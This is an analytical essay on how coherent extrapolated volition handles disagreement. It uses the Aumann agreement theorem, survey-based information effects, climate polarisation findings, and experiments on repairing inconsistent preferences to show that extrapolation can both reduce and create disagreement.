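# How Coherence Reduces Unresolvable Disagreement When Extrapolated Human Preferences Are Combined

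## What is combined, and what coherence means

People want incompatible things, so any procedure that tries to serve all of them needs a way to handle the conflicts. One such procedure is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for an AI far more capable than any human. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, and act on those wishes to the extent that they agreed. Yudkowsky wrote the paper for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He left aside the engineering problem of getting an AI to pursue this goal or any other.

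Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article by Yudkowsky and others, raises an obvious worry about disagreement: nobody can give everyone what they want, and whoever chooses how to combine people's wishes is really deciding what the AI will do. It answers that someone building such an AI still has better and worse options, and that doing what everyone would predictably agree on, once they knew what the AI knew, is "just about the least jerky thing you can do". How well this answers the worry depends on how much people would still disagree about once they had that knowledge, and on what happens where they disagree.

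### Fred and the two boxes

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along. He argues that Fred wanted the box with the diamond, and would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. He also points out that Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A and will wish he had chosen differently, which would not happen with box B.

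In the box example, all of these grounds support the same conclusion. In other cases they can conflict, since a person might end up happy with something they would have refused beforehand if fully informed. Yudkowsky's definition relies mostly on the last ground, the choice that a better-informed Fred would make.

Extrapolating a volition means working out that choice. Yudkowsky imagines an AI with a detailed model of each person's mind. The AI estimates what would happen if someone put new knowledge into that mind, had the person sit and think for a year, and checked their opinions after fifty years of growing up. He defines our coherent extrapolated volition as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together".

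The diamond case is an example of knowing more. Thinking faster, which Yudkowsky extends to include thinking better, applies when people have the facts but haven't worked out what follows from them. For example, you might plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, when another week's thought would have shown you a simple way using three ropes and a teddy bear.

The phrase "the people we wished we were" deals with desires we would rather not have. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. In fact Fred hates Steve, and his explanation is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow hatred. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

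People's views don't develop in isolation. To work out what people would want if they had grown up farther together, the AI has to model how they would influence one another as they matured, including the social forces that make them nicer. Arbital opens with a shorter list of changes (knowing what the AI knows, thinking as fast as it does, perfect self-knowledge and better self-control) that leaves out growing up together. This omission matters if extrapolation is expected to reduce conflict, because every change on the shorter list applies to each person separately.

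Under the 2004 definition, the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Under two further clauses, a person's volition includes only the desires that person would want it to include, and people's extrapolated wishes can rewrite the procedure or replace it entirely.

### Muddle, spread and distance

Yudkowsky named three quantities to track the different ways an extrapolation can go badly. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

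*Muddle* is self-contradiction. An example is a person who would not want a banana if they got one tomorrow, but would complain indignantly that they had wanted one if they didn't. Fred's volition about the boxes would be muddled if he refused to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he was wrong, yet would be bewildered and indignant at finding box A empty.

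*Spread* is unpredictability. There might be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on quantum chance, facts the AI lacks, or a calculation too large to carry out. Extrapolation can narrow the spread. For example, you may not know whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, but a nicer version of you would predictably move to Australia. Extrapolation can also widen the spread, because if you haven't decided what kind of person to become, many later decisions that depend on that choice are still open too.

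*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated volition to them as they are now. Fred's actual decision is at distance zero. At short distance, Fred would readily agree if someone explained, as he would about the diamond. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious in retrospect. Yudkowsky places the sparing of Steve at this distance. At long distance, present-day Fred cannot understand the result at all, which is different from finding it outrageous.

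Extrapolation can remove disagreement, but it does so by moving people's preferences away from the ones they hold now. Two people who disagree today might well agree after enough learning and growth, but the more of it they need, the less either can recognise the agreement as their own.

### Consistency in one person, coherence between many

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions. Those volitions must be free of muddle and spread on the matter in question, and no strong disagreement may counter them. He compares coherence to laser light. The wishes of Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis cancel out, but the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because each loves everyone.

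Consistency is a different property. A person is consistent when their own preferences and principles do not contradict one another. In an online comment of August 2008, Yudkowsky explained that the "coherent" in CEV means that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition. He wrote that the word "does not indicate the idea that an extrapolated volition is necessarily coherent", so it does not promise that each extrapolated person will be consistent. Where a person's extrapolation could lead to several different outcomes, the AI should keep acceptable routes open and not choose between them.

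Arbital gives the example of somebody who prefers onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking of the three toppings fits those choices. A helper still has sensible options, such as offering all three at once to see which one the person takes, or working out what the person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. The person also definitely prefers pizza without poison in it. A million people with circular tastes in toppings could therefore agree completely about the poison, and their preferences would be coherent on that question even though nobody's were fully consistent. Conversely, two people with completely opposed preferences can each be consistent while having no coherence between them.

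### Where disagreements come from

According to Yudkowsky, the procedure "doesn't force" people's volitions to cohere. It could find that there is nothing humanity wants in the relevant sense. He hoped that much disagreement rests on things that extrapolation would change anyway. People make different guesses about simple questions of fact and find poor solutions to problems they could have solved better. They are also inconsistent within themselves, acting on impulses that would count for less in the people they wish they were and making decisions they would not want their own volition to include.

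Unlike most conflicts of interest, disagreements over fact can't be usefully settled by splitting the difference. In Arbital's example, one scientist believes an electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and another believes it is a millionth of that. Neither wants to build the other's figure into an AI, and a compromise at 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams would make both unhappy. But they can agree on a method of finding out, and once they have the answer, whoever was wrong will no longer want the AI to use their original figure.

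Yudkowsky's list leaves out two further sources of disagreement, which extrapolation does much less to resolve. People may differ in their ultimate values, the things they care about for their own sake and would still care about after hearing every argument. Arbital concedes that people probably do not all share the same underlying moral questions, so two of them may reasonably expect their extrapolated volitions to differ. People may also make rival claims to the same thing. Yudkowsky's stock character Dennis believes that he ought to own the world. A second Dennis with exactly the same outlook would want the world for himself, so the two would be in total conflict. Convergence (people's values growing more alike) helps with this kind of dispute only if the values they come to share include some willingness to share the thing they both want.

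A single disagreement can have several of these sources. Yudkowsky's 2008 example was a dispute over abortion. One party might have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of. They might also have formed their idea of a person while confused about consciousness, or be giving weight to a religious upbringing whose influence they would disown if they noticed it. Correcting all of this could end the dispute or uncover a difference in ultimate values that the mistakes had hidden, and nobody can tell which from the way the two people argue now.

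A disagreement is unresolvable when it would remain after every party's extrapolation and no available option or trade would satisfy them all. Two friends who would still prefer different toppings after extrapolation can resolve their disagreement by ordering two pizzas. But if one friend wants pepperoni and the other is a vegetarian who holds that nobody should eat it, no division of the pizza would satisfy them both.

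### Gone, settled or left alone

So a disagreement can end up in three different states, and running them together makes the procedure look more powerful than it is.

A disagreement may disappear when people learn more. If Fred and a friend argue over which box to ask for and then learn where the diamond is, they have nothing left to argue about, and neither has given anything up.

Two people may be able to settle a disagreement without either changing their preferences. In an example from Arbital, two people ask for juice, but you can bring only one kind. You look for a kind they both like. If there isn't one, you find a kind that one likes and the other feels lukewarm about, and flip a coin or something similar to decide who wins. This works fairly well because the loser doesn't lose much. It would work poorly if either person regarded losing as a catastrophe, as is the case in many of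 the conflicts people worry about with powerful AI.

Disagreement may also remain on matters the AI should leave alone. On Arbital's account, if extrapolated humanity agrees that it doesn't want a runaway AI to turn everyone into paperclips, but agrees on nothing about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the first and not interfere with the second. The 2004 paper applies the same idea on a larger scale, proposing that where humanity's future course is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide.

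Leaving a disagreement alone works well when each side can go its own way, but when one side wants to stop what the other is doing, leaving it alone favours the side already acting. Yudkowsky mentions keeping chimpanzees in cages as a practice people might one day look back on as a crime. If extrapolated humanity stayed evenly split on the question, an AI that did not intervene would leave the chimpanzees in their cages.

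### How the proposal changed

Two days after writing his May 2004 account of CEV, Yudkowsky realised that he had been describing two things as if they were one. An *initial dynamic* is the process that a new AI starts with, meant to find out what process people would want in its place. A "Nice Place to Live" is a lasting arrangement in which CEV keeps setting the background rules of the world.

The confusion mattered especially for disagreement. Under the original rules, the AI's influence depended on the balance of agreement and opposition, so the outcome would resemble a political compromise. Yudkowsky still thought this was reasonable for a place to live, but it worried him as a starting point, because people who must compromise even on whether to keep compromising may never escape the first programmers' design. He therefore made the coherence rules optional in the initial dynamic and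 suggested that a strong enough win might rewrite that dynamic. These changes made any reassurance the rules offer minorities conditional.

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately after publication. That seems a little strong. He called the essay obsolete and wrote that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005, but he also wrote that the text wasn't far from the mark, and the definition survived the revision.

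The idea remains in the Arbital article, with lower expectations. The article presents CEV as a target for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with something very complicated, and recommends it for a project's second AI at the earliest, after a first one with a more limited task. It also credits coherence with "reducing expected unresolvable disagreements". The disagreements are "expected" because people must decide whether to support such a project before anyone has computed the result, and their decision depends on whether they can foresee being overruled on something they care about deeply. Under that heading, Arbital discusses how a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones, and mentions a parliamentary model in which delegates use their limited influence on what matters most to them. All of this concerns how volitions are combined after extrapolation.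 Correcting Fred's belief about the boxes happens before that step and doesn't depend on coherence, though it may remove more disagreement than any rule for combining what is left.

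## Correcting facts and reasoning

Knowing more and thinking faster are the easiest parts of extrapolation to defend, because hardly anyone wants to act on a false belief or a poorly made plan. Yudkowsky expected both to increase coherence by removing disagreements based on wrong guesses or poor solutions.

Learning where the diamond is would end Fred's argument with his friend, and better thinking can end arguments too. Suppose Fred wants to fetch a banana with the elaborate rig, and a neighbour objects because she needs the rope for her boat. With more thought, Fred would have found the simpler method, which takes only three ropes. The neighbour could have kept the rest, and their apparent conflict of interest would have ended without either of them compromising.

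However, people can also agree only because of a mistake, and correcting it then makes them disagree. So correction may not reduce total disagreement, even if every correction is an improvement.

### Ann, Ben and Cal

Suppose three people are deciding whether to support a policy. Each values its success at 10 and its failure at 0, and each bears a loss whether it succeeds or not. A person's score for the policy is 10 times the chance of success, minus their loss. They support the policy if the score is above zero.

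| | Cost | Believed chance of success | Score | Score at the true chance, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 0.8 | +5 | +3 |
| Ben | 3 | 0.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Cal | 8 | 0.9 | +1 | −2 |

At first Ann and Cal support the policy and Ben opposes it, so Ben disagrees with both of them. Then all three learn that the true chance is 0.6. Ben changes his mind and now agrees with Ann completely. Cal had overestimated a policy that costs him a lot, so he now opposes it. The correction removes the disagreement between Ann and Ben but exposes one between Ann and Cal. Ben and Cal still disagree, though they have swapped sides, so the number of disagreeing pairs remains two.

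If the example had included only Ann and Cal, the same correction would have turned their full agreement into full disagreement. It still would not have been a bad correction, because Cal would have regretted his support, just as Fred would have regretted his request for box A.

Ann and Ben support the policy if they think its chance of success is above 0.3, while Cal supports it only above 0.8. If all three share an estimate, they agree when it is below 0.3 or above 0.8, and Cal disagrees with the other two when it is in between. The true chance is 0.6, so Cal would disagree with Ann and Ben if all three knew it.

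But an estimate of 0.6 still leaves everyone unsure whether the policy will work. If an AI could find out that it will work, the scores would be +7, +7 and +2, and all three people would want it. If the AI found that it will fail, the scores would be −3, −3 and −8, and nobody would want it. So in this example, complete knowledge would end a conflict that partial knowledge leaves in place. It wouldn't help if Cal's cost were 12, because he would then lose 2 even if the policy worked, while Ann and Ben would each gain 7. Complete knowledge also isn't always available. If an outcome depends on quantum chance, for instance, even a very capable AI could offer people only a probability.

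### How exchanging opinions can produce agreement

In the example, somebody tells all three people the true chance. Without that help, people have to rely on their own evidence and what they can learn from one another. Whether they would reach a shared estimate matters for coherence and for some of the theorems about combining people's preferences.

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that, under certain conditions, two people must give an event the same probability. A *prior* is the probability someone gives to an event before receiving any private information, and a *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. The theorem states that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for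 an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two people have quite different information.

Aumann illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. Two people start out thinking every possible bias is equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw. Both now know that the tosses gave one head and one tail, so both change their estimate to 1/2.

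Agreement is harder to reach if neither person knows how many tosses the other has seen. Somebody who saw three heads in four tosses would also say 2/3, so neither can infer the other's evidence from the figure alone, and each may reasonably give their own tosses more weight. One exchange might not be enough, but Aumann's result implies that if they keep revising their figures and announcing the new ones, the figures will eventually match.

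The proof starts with the narrowest thing that is common knowledge between the two people, called P. P divides into several possibilities about what the first person has learned. Her posterior is common knowledge, so it must be the same number, q₁, under each of them. The probability of the event is therefore q₁ across the whole of P. The same reasoning applied to the second person gives q₂ across the whole of P. Both q₁ and q₂ are the probability of the same event given P, calculated from the same prior, so they must be equal.

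The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), explain the result by saying that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. That is a good way to understand it, but knowing the other person's opinion isn't always enough. Aumann gives a counterexample, which is easier to follow with names and weather added.

There are four equally likely cases, and it will rain in cases 1 and 4. The actual case is 1. Gina learns only that it is 1 or 2, so she puts the chance of rain at 1/2. Hugh learns only that it isn't 4, so he puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure. Gina knows that Hugh has ruled out case 4, and Hugh knows that Gina would say 1/2 whether she was left with cases 1 and 2 or cases 3 and 4. They still differ because their figures are not yet common knowledge. For all Hugh knows, the case is 3, and then Gina would be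 unable to rule out case 4 and wouldn't know his figure.

When they share their probabilities, Hugh says 1/3, which rules out case 4 for both of them. If the case were 3, Gina would now know it and her probability would drop to zero. She says 1/2 again, so Hugh also rules out case 3 and moves to 1/2. They now agree, but neither knows that it is certain to rain. Telling them the actual case would also have made them agree, but on the right answer. Yudkowsky's "knew more" requires agreement on the right answer, which the theorem does not guarantee.

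### What the theorem needs

The assumption of a common prior is the most controversial. Aumann attributes the main argument for it to John Harsanyi, who held that people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann had doubts, because people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily" about probabilities, which might be evidence against common priors. He didn't think this was conclusive, since each might suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning, or of ignoring unpleasant information.

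Thinking better should remove errors in reasoning but not a difference in priors. Suppose one person gives a policy a prior chance of 0.5 of working and another gives it 0.1, and both then see evidence that is four times as likely if the policy works as if it doesn't. If both reason perfectly, they arrive at 0.8 and about 0.31. If the evidence were a thousand times as likely, they would arrive at 0.999 and 0.991, and the difference would hardly matter. An AI would therefore need to worry about whose prior to use only on questions it couldn't settle outright, which may include some of the largest ones.

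Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, argues that a common prior isn't enough to guarantee agreement either. He points out that Aumann's proof also assumes four things are common knowledge: which prior the two people share, that both revise it by the standard rule for conditional probability, that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, and that both revise only on true information. If any of these assumptions is weakened, people can share a prior, have common knowledge of each other's estimates and still differ. Lederman has in mind scientists who have debated for decades and jurors at the end of a long trial, and he doesn't want to call them irrational just because they still disagree.

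This seriously limits what we can expect from human discussion. It is less of a problem for CEV, in which an AI would model what each person would want if they had the relevant facts, so nobody would need to infer those facts from someone else's stated opinion.

### Why it doesn't cover values

The theorem works because the two people are estimating the same thing. If Ann says 0.8 and Ben says 0.1, they can't both have the right probability for the information they jointly hold. But Ann's cost of 3 and Cal's cost of 8 can both be right, because each is the policy's cost to a different person. Ann and Cal could share a prior, talk until they both reached 0.6, understand each other's position perfectly and still want different things. Extending the theorem to values would require assuming that people's values are estimates of a single correct answer, which is a claim about ultimate values that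 the mathematics doesn't support.

As in the abortion dispute, though, an apparent difference in values may partly be a difference in beliefs. Perhaps Cal puts his cost at 8 because he expects to lose his job under the policy. If he would in fact keep it, learning this might lower his cost to 4, and he would then support the policy at a 0.6 chance of success. But if the 8 reflects how much he would hate moving house, and the policy really would make him move, more information won't lower his cost. How much real disagreement comes from beliefs is an empirical question.

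### Factual beliefs in moral disagreements

Psychologists call the beliefs about how the world works that people bring to a moral question *informational assumptions*. *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (Wainryb, 1991) examines their role in moral disagreement. Two people might disagree about whether parents may smack their children because one thinks it teaches children to behave and the other thinks it only frightens them. If each would switch sides on learning that the other was right about the effects, they disagree about the effects, and knowing more would end their disagreement.

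Moral psychologists disagree about whether correcting people's factual beliefs would change their moral judgments. Rationalists hold that factual assumptions help cause these judgments. Intuitionists hold that people judge automatically and then find assumptions to justify the judgment. If the intuitionists are right about smacking children, a parent who learned that it didn't work would often look for another reason to approve of it, so extrapolation would correct the belief without resolving the disagreement.

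Research on Israeli children shows how hard it can be to separate facts from everything else. Nisan and Koriat (1989) describe a 1984 study by Nisan in which children divided rewards between themselves and a partner. City children gave more to whoever had produced more. Children from kibbutzim, communal settlements where equality is a central norm, tended to divide the rewards equally regardless of output. Judging by what the children said, the two groups seemed to differ in how they interpreted the situation, not in which moral principles they applied.

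This may help Yudkowsky's case, since children with the same principles ought to be able to agree, but the explanation relies on what the children said about their own choices, which is the sort of evidence an intuitionist would distrust. It is also unclear what fact anyone could give them. A city child and a kibbutz child could both know exactly how much each partner had made and still see the task differently because of the norms they grew up with. Nisan and Koriat themselves count norms and values, as well as beliefs, among the things people need to interpret a moral dilemma. I expect a year in each other's communities would help these children more than learning more facts would, and such a year is closer to growing up together than to knowing more.

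### Simulating an informed public

Political scientists have tried to estimate what the public would want if it knew more. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) used policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies, which are large surveys of US voters. He compared people's actual answers with "fully informed" answers that he simulated from the same data. The basic idea is to compare well-informed people with less-informed people of similar background, and use the difference in their answers to predict what everyone would say if they were all well informed.

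Althaus found that low average knowledge and differences in knowledge between groups can significantly distort measures of public opinion. On some issues the public looked more progressive than it would have been if everyone were equally well informed, and on others more conservative. In the later *The Structure and Causes of Information Effects* (2010), Althaus again reported that these gaps in knowledge significantly influence surveyed opinion.

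This supports part of Yudkowsky's claim. If people's policy preferences didn't depend on what they knew, correcting their beliefs could hardly make them agree. But a shift in public opinion can either reduce or increase disagreement. Suppose 100 people split 70 to 30 on a question, which puts 2,100 pairs of people on opposite sides. If information moves the split to 90 to 10, the number of opposed pairs falls to 900, but if it moves the split to 50 to 50, the number rises to 2,500. Both shifts would count as large information effects, though the second would reduce coherence.

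The simulation also falls well short of full information. Nobody in it learns anything, and the simulated public can know no more than the best-informed people in the survey did. If those people were all wrong about what a policy would do, the simulated public is wrong too, and an AI that knew the policy's effects could predict quite different opinions. The method also assumes that less-informed people would come to think like well-informed people of similar background, but the two groups may differ in ways the survey didn't record. The simulation is best read as an estimate of what would happen if the whole public followed politics as closely as its keenest members, which is a much smaller change than CEV would involve.

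### When the better informed disagree more

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,540 US adults to test the common explanation that the public is divided over climate change because of ignorance of science. They measured respondents' scientific knowledge and skill with numbers, and asked how serious a risk climate change posed. According to Skeptical Science's *Scientific literacy and polarization on climate change*, they combined the two measures into a single factor and used regression to relate it to respondents' views.

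People with the highest scores were slightly less likely than those with the lowest to see climate change as a serious threat, whereas they should have been the most worried if ignorance were the problem. The gap between people of opposed cultural outlooks was also widest among the highest scorers.

Kahan and colleagues explain this as a conflict of interest. Everyone benefits if the public makes good use of the best science, but each person also has an interest in sharing the beliefs of the people close to them. One voter's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it may greatly affect their friendships. On this view, someone who is good with numbers is better at defending what their friends already think.

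The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show that learning science made anyone more polarised. People who score well on science questions may also follow politics more closely, or read more of what their own side publishes. General knowledge of science is also not the same as knowledge of the evidence about climate change. Skeptical Science concludes that the results falsify the theory that poor understanding of science explains the controversy. The results count heavily against the prediction that people with more scientific knowledge will be more concerned, but they don't show what people would think if they knew how much the climate was going to warm and what the warming would do to them.

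Polarisation can also arise without any wish to fit in. Suppose two people both start with a probability of 0.5 that something is dangerous, and an agency reports that it is. One thinks the agency is right nine times out of ten, and moves to 0.9. The other thinks it is right only three times out of ten, and moves to 0.3. A second, independent report of danger takes them to about 0.99 and 0.16. Both reason correctly from their beliefs about the agency, yet more such reports would push them further apart. If they learned how often the agency was right, the gap would close. Ideal knowledge would include facts about which reports to trust, whereas ordinary extra information is often just more reports.

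How far this helps depends on what "knew more" means for someone with a motive to resist the truth. An AI could model Fred as he would be if he already believed the truth, or it could model him hearing the evidence and deciding whether to believe it. In the second model, Fred might reject the evidence if his friends would never forgive him for accepting it. Yudkowsky's description of inserting new knowledge into a mind is closer to the first model. That avoids Fred's resistance to the fact, but he would still be loyal to his friends and might vote with them despite knowing the truth about the climate.

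In Yale University's press release, *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy* (2012), Kahan said that more information could help, as long as people could discuss it without any group feeling that accepting a piece of evidence meant betraying its own side. The remedy therefore includes both the facts and the setting in which people learn them.

### Learning that creates new wishes

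The people in the examples so far knew what they wanted and needed help only with how to get it. Learning can also give people new preferences. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting well and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a huge random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid, could end up empty. The hunter-gatherer has no opinion about this. After enough education he might have a strong one, and might then disagree with other people about how much computing power to spend on the question.

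Yudkowsky raises a similar difficulty with a version of Fred who is a hunter-gatherer and has never heard of AI. Before this Fred could say how someone should program one, he would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky expects that different possible futures for Fred would produce different programs, so this learning would increase the spread in his volition. If one man could reach different answers, two people who start from different places may well do so too. Yet Fred can already contribute something. He doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but Yudkowsky is confident that he wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips.

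## Making each person's preferences consistent

People can have all the relevant facts and still want things that don't fit together. Telling the pizza eater more about pineapple wouldn't fix his circular preferences, because he already knows how it tastes. Yudkowsky thinks everyone has this problem to some degree: "Any given human is inconsistent under reflection." Extrapolation therefore has to make people's preferences consistent as well as better informed. If two people disagree only because one is acting on an impulse he would disown, making his preferences consistent ends the disagreement. But there is usually more than one way to remove an inconsistency, and two people with the same one may remove it differently.

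### Breaking the pizza circle

Arbital notes that behavioural economists have found many circular preferences like the pizza eater's, and that you can create one by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. Each choice can have a sensible reason. The eater might choose onions over pineapple because he dislikes sweet things with cheese, pineapple over mushrooms because mushrooms are slimy, and mushrooms over onions because onions linger on his breath.

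His circular preferences can cost him money. Suppose he has a slice with onions and will pay 10p each time to swap his slice for one he prefers. He swaps onions for mushrooms, then mushrooms for pineapple, then pineapple for onions. He now has the kind of slice he started with and is 30p poorer. Once he notices this, he may well want to change his preferences.

Reversing any one of the three preferences would break the circle. If he decides that he likes onions more than mushrooms, his ranking becomes onions, pineapple, mushrooms. If he reverses his preference for onions over pineapple, it becomes pineapple, mushrooms, onions. If he reverses his preference for pineapple over mushrooms, it becomes mushrooms, onions, pineapple. Each change gives him a different favourite, and all three rankings are consistent, so he needs some other reason to choose between them.

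Arbital's suggestions for helping him all rely on something beyond his circular preferences. You could offer him all three toppings at once, work out what he would ask for if he knew his preferences were circular, measure his neurotransmitters to find out which topping he would enjoy most, or let him choose for himself and just make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. If what he would ask for varies wildly with how you explain the circularity, Arbital recommends going back to one of the other methods.

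These methods may give different results. He might choose onions when he sees all three toppings, yet enjoy mushrooms most. One of the less helpful responses Arbital lists is giving vegetarians pepperoni because it would taste best to them, which shows why enjoyment can't always decide the matter. The others are refusing to deal with the person until his preferences make sense, making error noises like a film robot, and giving him green peppers, which he likes less than any of the three toppings, because they are your favourite.

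### Why Fred gives up the killing

Fred wants to kill Steve but believes that hatred never justifies killing. This conflict raises the same problem with more at stake. Fred could become consistent by giving up either the wish or the belief. If he decided that hatred was a good reason to kill, he would no longer contradict himself, but he would kill Steve.

Yudkowsky chooses between these repairs by looking at how Fred hopes to change. Fred wants to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who won't hate anyone. The AI extrapolates his growth and finds that this hope gets stronger over the years, even after Fred realises that celestial beings are a myth. A less hateful Fred would repudiate the killing, so Yudkowsky keeps the belief and removes the wish to kill.

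Steve presumably wants to live, so this repair removes a very serious disagreement between him and Fred. It works because of the kind of person Fred wants to be. If Fred hated Steve just as much but was ashamed of his own squeamishness and hoped to become ruthless, the same method would remove his qualms and keep his wish to kill Steve. Making people more like who they wish to be therefore reduces conflict only if most of them wish to be kinder.

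Self-knowledge can have a similar effect. Arbital describes someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes this comes from the goodness of their heart. If they could see a printout of their emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind. Arbital also notes that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. A man who loves dancing but grew up ashamed of it could become consistent by losing either the love or the shame. If he now wishes he didn't want to dance, that wish may come from the shame.

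### Whether real people want to be consistent

Economists have tested whether people who break a rule of consistent choice want to correct themselves. Many of the tests use a pattern of choices that Maurice Allais described in 1953. Suppose you will draw one of 100 numbered tickets and must make two separate choices between a safe option and a risky one.

| | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
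|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| First choice, risky | £5,000 | £0 | £1,000 |
| Second choice, safe | £1,000 | £1,000 | £0 |
| Second choice, risky | £5,000 | £0 | £0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice, where it guarantees them £1,000, and the risky option in the second. This violates the statistician Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*, under which you ignore any tickets that pay the same whichever option you choose. If you cover the last column, the two choices are identical, so you should choose the safe option both times or the risky option both times.

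Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave people arguments about the principle and let them choose again. Many continued to violate it. But the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, so people lost nothing by sticking to their answers. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, tried again with 147 people whose choices had real consequences, and found that violations persisted even after the appeal of the principle had been explained.

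Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used a different method and got a more encouraging result. They described six standard rules of rational choice in abstract terms and paid people in a way that rewarded honest reports of which rules they wanted their decisions to follow. The same people then chose between lotteries. If someone's choices broke a rule they had selected, the experimenters showed them the conflict. They could then change their choices or withdraw their support for the rule (*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, 2026).

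Sixty per cent of the participants selected all six rules. Because people sometimes approve of anything that sounds official, the list also included control rules, and 64.5% selected none of these. This is good evidence that people were endorsing the standard rules in particular. When their choices conflicted with the rules, many people revised the choices. In an earlier draft, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2019) wrote that "a majority" wanted to follow the rules and revised their choices to fit, and concluded that most violations in their sample were mistakes. In the published abstract, they wrote only "many".

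The two methods may give different results partly because Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had already committed to the rules. People may feel foolish about breaking a rule they have just endorsed, but they can simply be unconvinced by an experimenter's argument for it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method is closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind, since it compares people's choices with principles they accept. But the other results matter too, because if somebody understands the sure-thing principle and still wants a guaranteed £1,000, an AI that made their choices obey it would be replacing their preferences with Savage's.

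### How repair can create disagreement

Suppose two people both take the safe option in the first lottery choice and the risky option in the second. After learning about the sure-thing principle, one decides to take the safe option both times and the other the risky option both times. Each has become more consistent, but they now disagree about both choices instead of agreeing.

The same thing can happen with moral views. Mia and Noah both believe that:

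1. nobody should kill one person to save more people;
2. if a runaway trolley is about to hit five people, a bystander should divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one;
3. diverting the trolley is no different from any other way of killing one person to save more.

To be consistent, a person has to drop at least one of these. The table shows the result of dropping each one, both in the trolley case and in a second case where a bystander can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

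| View dropped | Divert the trolley? | Push the man? |
|---|---|---|
| Kill nobody to save more | Yes | Yes |
| Divert the trolley | No | No |
| The cases do not differ | Yes | No |

Before they noticed the contradiction, Mia and Noah would both have diverted the trolley and refused to push the man. If Mia now gives up the ban on killing and Noah gives up diverting the trolley, they disagree about both cases. If Noah instead decides that the cases differ, he and Mia disagree only about pushing. They still agree about everything only if they drop the same view, which would happen one time in three if each chose which view to drop at random.

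The pizza circle works the same way. Two people who share it agree about every pair of toppings, but if they repair it differently they disagree about two pairs out of three. (If three people made the three different repairs and then voted on each pair, the majority would go round the original circle.)

However, some of the agreement that repair destroys wouldn't have counted for much. Under the 2004 definition, only volitions free of muddle produce coherence, and Yudkowsky also gives muddled opposition less weight. Repair can therefore reduce coherence even if nobody changes sides, because opposition to a plan gets more weight once the opponents resolve contradictions in their reasons.

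### Reflective equilibrium

Mia and Noah are trying to reach what philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which your general principles and your judgments about particular cases fit together. When a principle conflicts with your judgment about a case, you revise whichever you trust less. Nelson Goodman described this method for logic, and John Rawls made it famous in moral and political philosophy.

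*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) gives the example of someone who believes that we should maximise average well-being. The principle works well when she thinks about vaccination and giving to charity. Then somebody argues that eugenics could maximise well-being, and she feels sure that this wouldn't make it right. Reflective equilibrium allows her to ignore her reaction, put the case aside for later, change her principle, or change how strictly she applies it.

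The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that reflective equilibrium is weak as a method of inquiry because people who start with different judgments could end up in different equilibria, however carefully they reason. This could happen even if each person's reflection always led to one equilibrium. They suggested that a good method should make the views of people who follow it fully converge over time. They considered starting only from judgments that people are justified in holding, which would exclude some of the stranger ones.

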